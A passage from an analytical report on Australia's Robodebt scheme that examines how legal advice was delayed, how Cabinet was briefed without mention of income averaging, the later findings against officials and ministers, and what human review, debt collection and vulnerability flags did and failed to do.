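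DHS was slow to follow the recommendation. Holmes found a five-month delay in preparing the brief and delivering it to the Solicitor-General, and found that Leon was responsible for ensuring it was sent urgently. DHS never gave the minister, Stuart Robert, a copy of the March draft, although Holmes found that officials told him on 4 July of its existence and effect. Meanwhile, the department kept raising debts by the method its lawyers expected a court to reject.

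The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September, and Musolino handed it to Leon that day. Leon told Robert about it 35 days later, on 29 October. DSS administered the Act that the opinion interpreted but did not receive the opinion until 7 November. The next day Robert instructed Leon to stop using the tax data to raise debts.

Holmes did not suggest that Leon had acted in bad faith. She thought the hesitation might partly reflect a culture in both departments that predated Leon's appointment and discouraged people from passing on bad news. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that Leon had breached her obligations 13 times, including by failing to have the Solicitor-General briefed promptly and by delaying news of his opinion. Leon replied that she had acted with integrity. She was new to the scheme and had asked Musolino the right question more than once. But by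 late March 2019 she had a written answer that contradicted what she had told the Ombudsman, and she did not correct her statement.

### What the government has changed

Holmes concluded that neither department's lawyers had been properly independent. At DHS, the belief that averaging was a long-standing and lawful practice was so entrenched that lawyers at every level were unable to question it. Lawyers Weekly quoted her as calling their approach "remarkably passive" and expressing surprise that so many of them had paid so little attention to the sections of the Act that govern entitlement and debt.

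The Robodebt Royal Commission made thirteen recommendations about legal services. The statuses below come from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024).

| Recommendation | What it asks for | Status in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 19.1 | The Australian Government Solicitor sits on the panels that select chief counsel for DSS and Services Australia | Implemented |
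| 19.2 and 19.4 | Regular training for in-house lawyers on independence and on citing statutes and cases | Ongoing at Services Australia, implemented at DSS |
| 19.3 | Written practice standards for DSS lawyers | Implemented |
| 19.5 and 19.6 | Within three months of receiving draft advice, finalise it or record a decision not to, with reasons | Implemented at DSS, ongoing at Services Australia |
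| 19.7 | A review and simplification of the Legal Services Directions | Ongoing |
| 19.8 | More help for agencies in reporting significant legal issues | Ongoing |
| 19.9 | A written record of what the coordination office asks agencies about reporting, and their answers | Implemented |
| 19.10 | Guidance on when agencies must consult each other about advice and disclose it | Ongoing |
| 19.11 | Adequate resources for the coordination office | Implemented |
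| 19.12 | A duty on chief counsel to ensure compliance with the Directions and document dealings with the coordination office | Implemented |
| 19.13 | An agreement requiring DSS and Services Australia to consult on and disclose advice where their work overlaps | Ongoing |

The minister responsible for Services Australia gave a more favourable count at about the same time. The Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* (2024) reported that the agency had implemented 25 of the 26 recommendations it was leading, with 11 of them awaiting final assurance from an independent body. The exception concerned data-matching. The "ongoing" entries for Services Australia's lawyers may therefore mean that the work was finished but the independent body had not yet signed it off.

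A recommendation reported as "implemented" may also have been changed. Holmes recommended a three-month limit on drafts. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, under the new DSS guidance external advice must not stay in draft indefinitely, and lawyers should finalise it as soon as practicable. The department's description doesn't mention three months. Services Australia's lawyers must put a note on file if they can't finalise a draft, but again no deadline is stated. However, guidance for all agencies now bars them from disregarding advice because it is a draft, or leaving it unfinished because it is unwelcome.

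The government has acted on recommendation 19.7. New Legal Services Directions took effect on 2 March 2026. The law firm Lander & Rogers compared them with the old ones in *New Commonwealth legal services directions commenced 2 March 2026* (2026). An agency that wants advice on another agency's legislation must now show that agency the draft and give it a reasonable chance to comment. If the advice is likely to matter to another agency, the agency seeking it must tell that agency about the request as well as share the result. Under that rule, Services Australia would have had to tell DSS that it was consulting the Solicitor-General.

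But agencies may agree in writing to share advice on different terms, so the effect on DSS and Services Australia depends partly on any such agreement between them. The old Directions had already required DSS to share the 2014 advice and DHS to share the Solicitor-General's opinion, so a clearer duty helps only if somebody notices when an agency ignores it.

The thirteen recommendations make it more likely that legal advice will be final and that the right people will see it, but none covers what an agency should do with a programme once its lawyers have advised that it is unlawful. After Leon received the Solicitor-General's signed opinion, DHS took more than six weeks to formally stop averaging.

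### A procedure for the next system

The evidence supports a procedure with four parts.

1. The agency puts its legal question in writing and attaches a description of what the system actually does, including what happens when a person doesn't reply and how often. The lawyers asked about the "last resort" needed to know that DHS resorted to it in most cases. The question and description stay attached to the answer, and any material change to the system requires a new question.

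2. The lawyers give a final answer by a fixed date. Three months is a reasonable outer limit before a system starts, but it is too long for one that is already sending out debts. A draft counts as the current advice until a final version replaces it. If officials want to ask a narrower question later, the new advice has to explain what is wrong with the old one.

3. One senior post, named in advance, owns the answer. Attaching the duty to a post means that it passes to the next person automatically, whereas the Clayton Utz draft got lost when Essex changed jobs. The owner sends adverse advice to the minister, the agency head and the department responsible for the Act on the same day. The chief counsel should have the right to send it too, because Musolino's evidence suggests that a lawyer may not be willing to confront the executive whose programme is in question.

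4. If the answer is adverse, the agency stops the affected step until it has changed the system, Parliament has changed the law, or a more senior lawyer has given a reasoned opinion the other way.

Officials will object most to the stop rule, because it lets one cautious lawyer halt a lawful programme. The agency can limit that risk by going quickly to the Solicitor-General and pausing only the disputed step. DHS could have kept collecting payslips and raising debts based on them. A delay would have cost the government little in genuine debts, because the scheme already reached back about five years and Parliament had removed the six-year limit on recovery by January 2017. People who paid debts they did not owe had to wait years for refunds.

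Under the rule, the 2014 advice would have kept DHS from starting Robodebt. If everyone had missed that advice, the rule would have stopped averaging in August 2018, when Clayton Utz delivered its draft, or in March 2019 at the latest.

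## Briefing Cabinet and holding ministers and officials to account

Legal advice can't stop an unlawful measure if the ministers who approve it never learn of the advice. When Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved Robodebt on 25 March 2015, officials had omitted both averaging and the DSS advice that it needed new legislation from the New Policy Proposal. Holmes and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) agree that this happened but disagree about who knew and whether the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet should have noticed.

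### What ministers answer for

Under Australia's Westminster system, ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, whether or not they are personally at fault. They also answer to one another in Cabinet. The Cabinet Handbook, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission quoted, made ministers fully responsible for the "content, quality, and accuracy" of the advice they put to Cabinet, and required them to include enough detail about risk for their colleagues to make an informed decision.

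Ministers can personally check very little of what departments put to them. The Expenditure Review Committee, which decides on spending, met for four to six hours at a time over the six to eight weeks before the Budget. Robodebt was part of one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. Members worked mostly from "green briefs", the Department of Finance's summaries of each proposal, and seldom looked at the proposals themselves. They treated the signature of a department's secretary as a warranty that officials had found and explained all the issues.

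Ministers are responsible for statements that, in practice, only officials can verify. This works if officials report accurately and somebody bears the consequences when they don't.

### From the February minute to the March proposal

DHS officials conceived the scheme, but they knew roughly what ministers wanted. The government that took office in 2013 listed budget control second among its priorities. According to Holmes's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the social services minister proposed in July 2014 a government-wide strategy for recovering debts. His successor, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

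On 12 February 2015 DHS sent Morrison and Marise Payne, the human services minister, an Executive Minute, which is a brief asking for a decision. Officials were fairly candid in it, explaining that the fortnightly income test limited how they could change their case reviews and that DSS had advised that "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative" (quoted in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*). Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that DHS should develop the proposal and work with DSS on the changes to policy and law.

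Within a week DHS was looking for a way to proceed without the legislation. Malisa Golightly, the DHS deputy secretary, told Serena Wilson, her counterpart at DSS, that this was what Morrison wanted. Wilson told her that DHS could not change how it calculated income without legislation, which DSS regarded as non-negotiable. On 27 February Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager in charge of the proposal, told two DSS officials that a revised version would not use averaging. He then had the draft reworded to match, but DHS still intended to average the income of anyone who didn't reply.

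The draft was ready by 3 March, and the committee approved the measure 33 days after Morrison signed the minute. The wording changed a great deal in that time, but the numbers hardly changed.

| | Minute, February 2015 | New Policy Proposal, March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Described | Not mentioned |
| Legislation | Needed, according to DSS | Not required |
| How DHS assesses income | A new approach | No change |
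| Planned reviews | 866,857 | 866,857 |
| Gross savings | $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

Withnell gave two accounts of what he had meant. He told Holmes that DHS had abandoned averaging before the proposal went to Cabinet, but told the National Anti-Corruption Commission he had believed that staff would average only as a last resort, after a full investigation. His written submissions then argued that there was too little evidence of what he had said at the meeting. Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner who ran the investigation, rejected both accounts and this argument. Withnell admitted telling the DSS officials there would be no averaging, without making an exception for a last resort. He also knew that DHS could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand. In July 2015 he edited a draft brief which reported that 60 per cent of people in the pilot had not responded and that DHS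 had raised debts against them from the tax data. He said he must not have noticed that part.

Kilgour found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS and that this was serious corrupt conduct. Holmes had concluded that he also set out to mislead Cabinet, but Kilgour was not satisfied that he did. She thought his colleagues might have persuaded him by late February that averaging income when a recipient did not respond was no different in principle from the occasional averaging done in earlier years, and so needed no legislation. Her distinction is narrow but sensible, because an official can lie about how a system works to get past an objection he sincerely thinks is wrong.

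Kilgour thought Withnell had acted mostly out of exhaustion and had given up insisting on integrity "in favour of a quieter life". Witnesses described Golightly as a bully who delivered results at her subordinates' expense, but Kilgour found no evidence that Golightly had told Withnell to lie, and several witnesses thought Golightly was honest. Kilgour also blamed a rushed timetable, the compliance branch's ignorance of social security law and its failure to involve DHS's lawyers properly.

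### How the savings depended on averaging

The projected savings come to about $1,270 per planned review. At that rate, staff investigating 30,000 cases a year would have saved about $114 million over three years, roughly a tenth of the projection. They might have saved more, because they would have started with the largest discrepancies, but Kilgour was clear that DHS could not have reached its target without automatic averaging. Anyone who believed that DHS had dropped averaging should have wondered why the savings had fallen by only $100 million.

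Legislation was an unattractive alternative. Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and Holmes thought this would certainly have met opposition. Senior public servants generally understood that a measure was less likely to go ahead if it needed votes from minor parties and independents in the Senate, although Kathryn Campbell, the DHS secretary, told the NACC that this was not her experience.

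Officials therefore had a strong incentive not to mention the averaging. If they described it, they would have to admit that it needed legislation, which would delay the measure and might sink it. Removing it would lose most of the savings.

The savings figure also shaped how DHS described the measure in public. In a written answer published by the Parliament of Australia, DHS named the data match as the main source of savings. At a Senate hearing, Campbell described asking 800,000 customers which of two figures for their income was correct. Campbell did not mention what DHS would do if customers failed to answer, which was the source of most of the trouble.

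### Whether Morrison should have asked

Morrison had signed the minute, so Holmes concluded that he knew averaging was the basis of the proposal and that DSS thought it needed legislation. A month later he took a proposal to Cabinet saying that no legislation was needed, with no explanation of why DSS had changed its mind. Holmes thought that his duties under the Cabinet Handbook required him to ask, and that by not asking he "allowed Cabinet to be misled". She referred him to the NACC to consider whether he had known that the proposal was misleading, or had dishonestly avoided finding out.

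Kilgour was not surprised that Morrison had seen no conflict between the minute and the New Policy Proposal. Departments often disagree about a proposal at first and settle their differences as they develop it, so ministers tend to wait for the result. The minute only authorised further work, whereas the New Policy Proposal was the departments' final advice. Morrison was not a lawyer, and the Department of Finance, which must have understood where the savings came from, had raised no problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he was entitled to rely on the departments and that the fault lay with them, particularly DSS.

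Kilgour also found no evidence that Morrison had asked anyone to avoid legislation, despite what Golightly had told Wilson. She reasoned that if Morrison had suspected a deception, he would have expected it to come out and damage him politically, so he would have had little reason to keep quiet.

The two inquiries disagree about what he would have been told if he had asked. Holmes thought Wilson would have told him that DHS had dropped averaging. Kilgour thought the DSS secretary, Finn Pratt, would have passed the question to Wilson and her staff, and the answer would have been that DSS now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. By 25 March, the two officials Withnell had misled knew averaging was still in the proposal and had come to accept DHS's argument for it, but Wilson apparently still believed it had been dropped.

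On Kilgour's own findings, people at DSS had two incompatible reasons for saying that the measure needed no legislation. Anyone told that averaging was gone could easily have asked where the savings were coming from, and anyone told that it was still there could have asked which lawyer had said it was now lawful. DSS's most recent legal advice, from 2014, was against it.

Kilgour argues persuasively that Morrison was not dishonest. But Holmes seems to have the better argument on whether Morrison should have asked why a warning he had accepted in February was missing in March. Kilgour reasoned that Morrison could hardly be blamed for accepting a reassuring answer, but that does not settle whether he should have sought one. The question would have taken one sentence, though a minister with 51 proposals to read has some excuse for not asking it.

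In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result. He pointed out that officials had conceived the scheme and that the Cabinet proposal had included a pilot as a safeguard. He maintained that implementation began after he left the portfolio, but the pilot started in April 2015, about five months before he moved.

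Two of Morrison's other claims go too far. He had given evidence that officials told him averaging was an established practice. Holmes rejected that evidence as untrue, and he wrote that the NACC's findings demonstrate that it "was not untrue". Kilgour did find that DHS had long used averaging as a last resort, after a compliance officer searched thoroughly for better information. But she expressly left open whether anyone had told Morrison this. He also wrote that history would have been very different if DSS had not withheld its advice that the scheme needed legislation. DSS did fail to include that advice in the March proposal, but the advice was in the minute he signed in February.

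### What Campbell knew

Holmes made three findings against Campbell, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected all of them. The most serious was that she knew the New Policy Proposal would mislead Cabinet and stayed silent. Campbell had read the minute, and Holmes thought it would be an "extraordinary oversight" for someone so senior not to notice that the proposal no longer mentioned averaging.

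Campbell answered that she had been checking the costings of 58 budget measures and had left legal questions to DSS. Her department had about 34,000 staff, and she had delegated this measure to Golightly, whose office was more than 20 kilometres away. Kilgour accepted that Campbell could have missed the change. Pratt had missed it too, although his department was responsible for the law, and nobody suggested that he had meant to deceive Cabinet.

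Kilgour also found it hard to imagine a motive. She thought a successful career official would not risk prosecution for the uncertain gratitude of another department's minister, especially when the illegality would probably soon be discovered. The government took more than four years to admit the problem, which weakens that last point. But Holmes had no direct evidence of intent, and it is plausible that an overloaded secretary would read the costings and skip the rest.

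The second finding was that Campbell had halted the legal advice on averaging in January 2017. The timing does not fit this finding well, because she returned from leave on 10 January and the lawyers went on exchanging drafts until 13 January. These lawyers told Kilgour that nobody had instructed them to stop. On 20 January Campbell wrote in an email that the department had to make sure the scheme was "in accordance with the law".

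The third concerned PwC, a consulting firm that DHS hired in February 2017 to review the scheme. PwC completed its final report but never delivered it, and DHS still paid the last invoice of almost $470,000. Kilgour concluded that Golightly had probably decided without Campbell to turn down the report, because she feared it would become public through a leak or a freedom of information request. PwC had already shown the minister the same problems in a slide presentation protected by Cabinet confidentiality. Even on this more charitable account, a senior official turned down a publicly funded report to keep it from the public.

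The Australian Public Service Commission had reached the same view of these three allegations in September 2024, a year and a half before the NACC. But it upheld six others against Campbell. In 2017 she did not ensure that DHS sought legal advice on the scheme, respond adequately to public criticism and whistleblowers, look into the legal objections raised at the administrative law conference, or tell her minister about them. She also allowed a culture, including abusive behaviour by a deputy secretary, that kept problems from being properly considered. She caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or should have known, that the debts might be wrong.

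The later inquiries cleared Campbell of deceit, but she was still responsible for serious neglect. Gordon de Brouwer, the Public Service Commissioner, accepted that a secretary cannot know everything, but wrote that "simply saying 'but I wasn't told' does not cut it".

### Tudge, Porter and Robert

*Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from Holmes's report by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, includes several of her findings about Alan Tudge, the human services minister in 2016 and 2017. Throughout 2016 DHS told him about record numbers of reviews and large savings, but not about the problems staff were reporting. On 10 January 2017 he learned that a long-serving Centrelink worker had told a journalist about incorrect debts. Within fifteen minutes he had dictated a response that didn't address incorrect debts, though he did ask Campbell to call him about the allegations.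 Holmes found that he knew the scheme was producing inaccurate debt notices, including some based on averaging.

Holmes also criticised Christian Porter, who followed Morrison as social services minister, as the Goulburn Post reported.

Stuart Robert, the minister who ended the practice in November 2019, had earlier defended it with figures on the accuracy of the debts. According to Shorten in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Holmes found that Robert was citing statistics he "knew could not be right". Ministers have to support government policy in public, even when they disagree with it, but Holmes said that nothing compels them to say things they know, or have good reason to suspect, are false.

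RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* quotes statements Robert and Tudge made when the Royal Commission's report came out. Robert described himself as the minister who had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme. Tudge said his lawyers had found no basis for successfully prosecuting him.

The claim that nothing had changed continued long after the Cabinet process. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten, the government services minister in 2023, recalled that Morrison had repeated it in Parliament as prime minister. Shorten was Morrison's political opponent, but Holmes also found that officials and ministers had constantly misrepresented the scheme in this way.

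### Breaches, sanctions and the missing prosecutions

The Australian Public Service Commission examined 16 current and former public servants and found that 12 of them had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Campbell had 12 breaches, her successor Renée Leon had 13, and the other ten people had 72 between them. One act can breach several parts of the code, so there were fewer than 97 separate failures. For example, Campbell's 12 breaches came from six upheld allegations.

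Only four of the twelve still worked for the public service. According to de Brouwer's statement, the independent advisers recommended sanctions for all four, ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions, but one retired before any sanction could take effect. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* reports sanctions against all four. If de Brouwer's more detailed account is right, at most three were sanctioned. The only formal consequence for the eight who had already left is that for five years they must disclose the finding, if asked, when they seek work with the public service. The Public Service Commission named only the two former secretaries.

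Former secretaries disputed the Australian Public Service Commissioner's power to make findings about them, arguing that the Public Service Act did not allow investigations of people who no longer headed an agency. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* explains that Parliament amended the Act in August 2024 to allow these investigations and validated the reviews already under way. Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes had asked for this power in recommendation 23.7. She also wanted the Act to allow a formal disciplinary declaration against former secretaries and other former employees. The Public Service Commission's account of the amendment covers only the power to investigate.

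The NACC took even longer because it first declined to pursue Holmes's referrals. It reversed that decision only after its Inspector found "officer misconduct" in how the NACC's head handled a conflict of interest. Geoffrey Nettle, the retired judge who reconsidered the referrals, pointed out that the conduct Holmes alleged could be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. He thought an investigation was in the public interest even if it found too little evidence, because the NACC could then publish that result.

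Kilgour held 35 days of hearings between August and October 2025, all in private. The law allows public hearings only in exceptional circumstances, and she was concerned that they could prejudice a trial or unfairly damage reputations. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), MP Kate Chaney argued that the secrecy limited how much the findings could help the people affected.

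The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not send prosecutors its case against Withnell or Wilson, whom it had found corrupt for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission can compel witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors could not use the key admissions it had obtained. It judged that there was too little other evidence to prove either case beyond reasonable doubt.

### Whether accountability failed

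Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when Centrelink took $11,500 from her bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She told reporters that the lack of consequences for officials was "grossly disappointing but not surprising", according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Her disappointment is understandable, because DHS took money from recipients without proving that they owed it. The officials responsible, by contrast, were told of the allegations against them and could reply, and those allegations had to meet a demanding standard of proof.

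But those protections were right, and the recipients should have had them too. Kilgour agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms but held that even serious maladministration is often not corruption. She quoted Federal Court judge Murphy's remark that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation. The corruption findings look about right on the evidence she had.

Accountability is weak for people who were careless rather than corrupt. Officials who had resigned or retired faced almost no consequences. The public service code doesn't apply to ministers, who answer for carelessness only to Parliament, their party and the voters. Each person in the chain could also say they had relied on someone else: Morrison on Pratt's signature, Wilson on DHS's assurance that averaging was gone, and Campbell on DSS to get the law right. Most of these explanations are reasonable individually,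 but together they meant that nobody had checked whether the measure was lawful.

### What Holmes wanted Cabinet to see

Six of the recommendations listed by the Robodebt Royal Commission concern the documents behind a budget measure.

| Recommendation | What Holmes asked for | What it would have meant in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 | Every New Policy Proposal states whether the measure needs legislation to be lawful, as distinct from legislation to authorise the spending | Little on its own, since officials had already answered "not required" |
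| 15.2 | Any legal advice on that question goes with the proposal to other agencies and Cabinet ministers | Ministers would have received the 2014 advice |
| 15.3 | Where such advice exists, the proposal states whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed it and agrees | Ministers would have known whether anyone outside DSS had checked it |
| 15.4 | The checklist makes clear what the advice is, which legal risks it covers and who gave it | Officials would have had to name the source of "not required" |
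| 15.5 | Services Australia and DSS record the assumptions and data behind compliance measures | DHS would have had to write down what it assumed about people who did not reply |
| 15.6 | The two agencies give that record to the Department of Finance when it checks the costings | Finance could have tested how much of the saving relied on averaging |

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in February 2026 that the government had implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations 15.1 to 15.5. The NACC's list did not include recommendation 15.6.

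Recommendations 15.2 and 15.3 are weak because they apply only to legal advice that already exists, so an agency that expects unfavourable advice can comply by not seeking any. DHS did not ask its own lawyers about averaging before the Cabinet decision. Kilgour described the first five recommendations as requiring independent advice, but their text contains no such requirement. She thought the most effective safeguard would be to attach a formal opinion from an independent lawyer that the measure is lawful to the proposal before it goes to the committee. She also thought competent independent advice would very probably have prevented Robodebt from being approved without legislation. She made no recommendation of her own because she considered Holmes's sufficient, but her stricter rule would be better.

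### Questions to answer in writing

A minister can't closely question every budget proposal, but few proposals use an automated system to take money or benefits from individuals. For those, a minister could reasonably insist on written answers before giving approval. The answers should go to Cabinet with the proposal.

1. **What will the system do if a person doesn't reply, and how many people do you expect not to reply?** DHS's savings depended on the answer, and most people in the 2015 pilots did not make contact.

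2. **Which section of the law permits each step, and which lawyer has confirmed it?** The lawyer's opinion should come with the description of the system that the lawyer received.

3. **Has anyone in government ever advised that this is unlawful or needs legislation? If that advice no longer applies, what changed: the system, the law or the interpretation?** In March 2015 DSS officials would have given conflicting answers.

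4. **How much would the measure save if an official examined each case before raising a debt?** A large drop shows how much the savings depend on removing human review.

5. **How often will the system be wrong, and how do you know?** The estimate should come from cases in which staff have obtained the actual payslips, not from a test against the system's own rules.

6. **What pilot result would make you stop, and who will send me the results?** Golightly decided that the July 2015 draft brief on the pilot should not go to Campbell. Whoever evaluates a pilot should report to the minister and the secretary at the same time.

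7. **Who checked each answer personally?** The secretary of the department responsible for the law should sign the legal answers, and the secretary of the agency running the system should sign the rest. If either is relying on another department's assurance, the answer should name the person who gave it and include the evidence.

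## Deciding what staff check before a debt is raised

DHS staff handled every case by hand in the 2015 version of Robodebt. DHS left them out of most cases when it moved the scheme online in 2016, then brought an officer back in 2017 to carry out a step before averaging. DHS raised unlawful debts in every version, so knowing that a person handled a case doesn't tell us much. It also matters what that person could see, what evidence they could get and whether they could change the result.

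### What staff did in each version

DHS's 2004 data-matching protocol committed it to reviewing discrepancies by hand, but Holmes found that DHS did not keep to this under the scheme, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* reports that DHS removed the requirement in November 2016. By then DHS had been raising debts without employers' pay records for sixteen months.

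| Version | What staff did | Evidence from employers | What staff could change | What ran without staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Checked the riskiest files and contacted the recipient | Dated pay records, if the recipient couldn't explain the gap | The whole result | The data match |
| PAYG Manual Intervention, 2015–16 | Contacted the recipient and applied the tax data if there was no reply | Not a routine step | The earnings figures, if the recipient sent better ones | The data match |
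| Online Compliance Intervention, 2016–17 | Sent callers to the website and assisted some vulnerable people | Not a routine step | Very little | The match, the averaging, the debt and the penalty |
| Employment Income Confirmation, 2017–18 | Searched the file, telephoned twice, then applied the tax data | Not a routine step | The earnings figures, if there was verified evidence | The match and the arithmetic |

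The 2015 version is the best test of whether a human handler was enough, because staff did nearly all the work. DHS piloted it in May and June on 1,000 people, then another 1,600. About 60 per cent did not respond, far more than DHS had assumed in the budget process. In a passage reproduced by Self Employed Australia, Holmes pointed out that if the same share did not respond at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. That would have been about 520,000 reviews. DHS began regular operation on 1 July 2015 anyway, and its use of averaging rose sharply while staff were still doing the work by hand.

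In the online version, recipients entered their own information and the computer completed the process. The Centrelink worker who contacted a journalist in January 2017 said that officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence that the recipient or employer had already provided. An officer might therefore have been unable to use the right payslip even when it was on file.

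DHS then added the manual step, but told officers to ignore the person's own earnings reports unless someone had verified them. DHS kept averaging income through the scheme's last version.

### Having no reviewer, a powerless one or the wrong rule

The online version of Robodebt mostly had no human reviewer. If a recipient did not respond, the computer could average their income and raise a debt without an official looking at their file. An agency can fix this by assigning an official to check the file before it raises a debt.

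The officials people reached often couldn't help them. DHS had told officers to direct callers online, and it was sending out 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files staff had previously investigated in a year. Even with full powers, the old workforce could not have examined those cases properly. Some of the employees who gave evidence to Holmes felt they were at risk of making wrong decisions and giving people wrong advice about their rights, though she did not assume that all staff shared their experience. To fix this failure, an agency has to give reviewers more time and the authority to get evidence and override the computer.

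Neither change would have fixed the 2015 version, because DHS had given its employees the wrong rule. An employee could read the file carefully, write to the recipient, wait for a reply and follow every instruction, and still raise an unlawful debt. Because DHS had instructed its staff to use the average, the main problem was not automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output despite contradictory evidence.

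When criticism intensified in early 2017, DHS added a manual review before debts were raised but kept the income-averaging rule. Holmes accepted that Tudge, who introduced the review, partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image.

Averaging became less common, though DHS made other changes at the same time. In the online version, DHS had raised averaged debts against 76 per cent of people. Under Employment Income Confirmation, about 52 per cent of first letters led to a debt and 52 to 66 per cent of debt calculations used averaging, so perhaps 27 to 34 per cent of people who received letters had an averaged debt.

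But this version was also much larger, with 681,292 reviews according to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission. At those rates, DHS would have raised about 185,000 to 235,000 averaged debts with the manual step in place, roughly twice the number it had raised online by late January 2017. The estimate is rough, because the averaging rates also cover the final version of the scheme, but it suggests that DHS raised more unlawful debts with an officer in the process than without one.

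Even the announcement that ended averaging blurred the difference between who checks a debt and what rule they apply. In November 2019, DHS told employees that staff would replace the computer-driven averaging method, according to The New Daily's *'Remarkable turnaround'* (2019). But staff had been applying that method since 2015. The important change was that DHS would now need other evidence before it raised a debt.

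### How recipients came to do the checking

DHS deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number out of the first letters. According to the overview of Holmes's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times, the employees who set up the system had taken advice on "behavioural insights" and wanted to push recipients online, because the savings depended on keeping recipients away from staff. DHS still worded the letters as a demand, with the phrase "You need to tell us".

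Many people never saw the letter. DHS sent it to the postal address or online government account it had on record, but a former recipient might have moved or stopped checking the account years earlier. Others received it but did not understand what they had to do, or thought their dealings with Centrelink were long over.

The online form showed an employer's name, a total and a period, and asked the person to confirm them. The first person in the earlier worked example could have truthfully confirmed the employer's total and received the same false debt as someone who never replied. DHS did not warn people that it would use their answers this way.

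DHS had not tested these screens on users before the full release. It planned to test them in 2017, by which time it had already sent many thousands of letters. People had trouble uploading documents, and the site sometimes went down. DHS's own compliance officers struggled with it too.

To correct the tax data, a person needed payslips that could be five years old. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Some people had left a job on bad terms, or did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. Clarke wrote in a case study of the scheme that recipients had to "prosecute their innocence". The *Carney Public Lecture 2025* (2026) describes this as part of a wider trend of governments shifting welfare administration onto citizens.

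DHS then added the 10 per cent penalty. In later internal legal advice, DHS seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. Holmes called this an "extraordinary assumption". The reasoning was circular, because DHS used an unproven debt as evidence of misconduct and then increased the debt to punish that misconduct.

### How often the debts were wrong

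The published figures do not show how many debts were wrong. DHS reported that about 80 per cent of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate, which DHS denied. A letter that did not lead to a debt still caused someone a lot of trouble, but it was not necessarily a miscalculation. The 80 per cent figure does not show that the debts were right either, because a person could be given a debt simply for not replying.

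DHS had much better evidence before Cabinet approved the scheme. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95 per cent differed. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, and some may have been trivial. But when an agency has no evidence, it should not fall back on a method that almost never reproduces the manual result.

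DHS usually defended itself by saying it had not changed how it calculated debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) responded that the information used in the calculation had changed.

### Collecting the money

After notifying a person of a debt, DHS could also collect it with little human involvement. Current recipients had 28 days to agree to a repayment plan. After that, DHS automatically withheld part of their benefit.

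DHS could use garnishee notices to recover money from former recipients' tax refunds, savings, wages and compensation payments. These notices order a third party to hand over money it owes or holds for someone. Employees prepared some of them, but the computer generated the vast majority. DHS could also stop a debtor from leaving the country. In June 2018 Michael Keenan, then the human services minister, approved a proposal to use these travel bans on people with Robodebt debts, commenting, "We can go harder with this measure."

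Private debt collectors worked on commission, and DHS gave them extra time to pursue the rest of a debt if they secured part of it. DHS required collectors to warn people about the severe measures DHS could take against them. Holmes found that DHS had designed the recovery process and closely managed the collectors, so it can't pass the blame for their conduct to outsiders.

Before anyone took the money, a reviewer at this stage could still have prevented a loss by asking what evidence supported the debt. Some people first heard of the debt when a collector called, so they had never had a chance to supply that evidence themselves.

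### Flags that missed vulnerable people

DHS knew that some recipients could not safely go through an online debt review. To identify them, it relied on vulnerability indicators, which are flags on a Centrelink record showing that a person may need extra support. In the online version, DHS sent these people a different letter and offered them a review with help from staff.

The flags missed many people who needed that help. DHS decided that the flags for released prisoners and people with significant caring responsibilities were not relevant to compliance reviews. At least some of the time, it offered staff assistance only to people with a current flag, even if their record showed earlier ones. This was a poor fit for a scheme that went back five years, because many of the people it targeted had left the benefits system and had no recent contact with anyone who might update their record.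 Osborne and Torre (2023) reported in *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities* that social service providers had criticised the government in 2018 for bypassing safeguards for vulnerable recipients.

Holmes called the flags "a hopelessly inadequate means of protecting that cohort". She accepted that an agency has to ration extra help, but thought this was a reason to choose more carefully who gets it.

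### What the scheme did to people

Recipients told the Royal Commission that they felt vilified and worn down. Some had paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't find the documents, or couldn't face looking for them. One recipient quoted by The Canberra Times spent hours on the phone without anyone listening, and felt as if a court case was coming over a few hundred dollars a week. Holmes wrote that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

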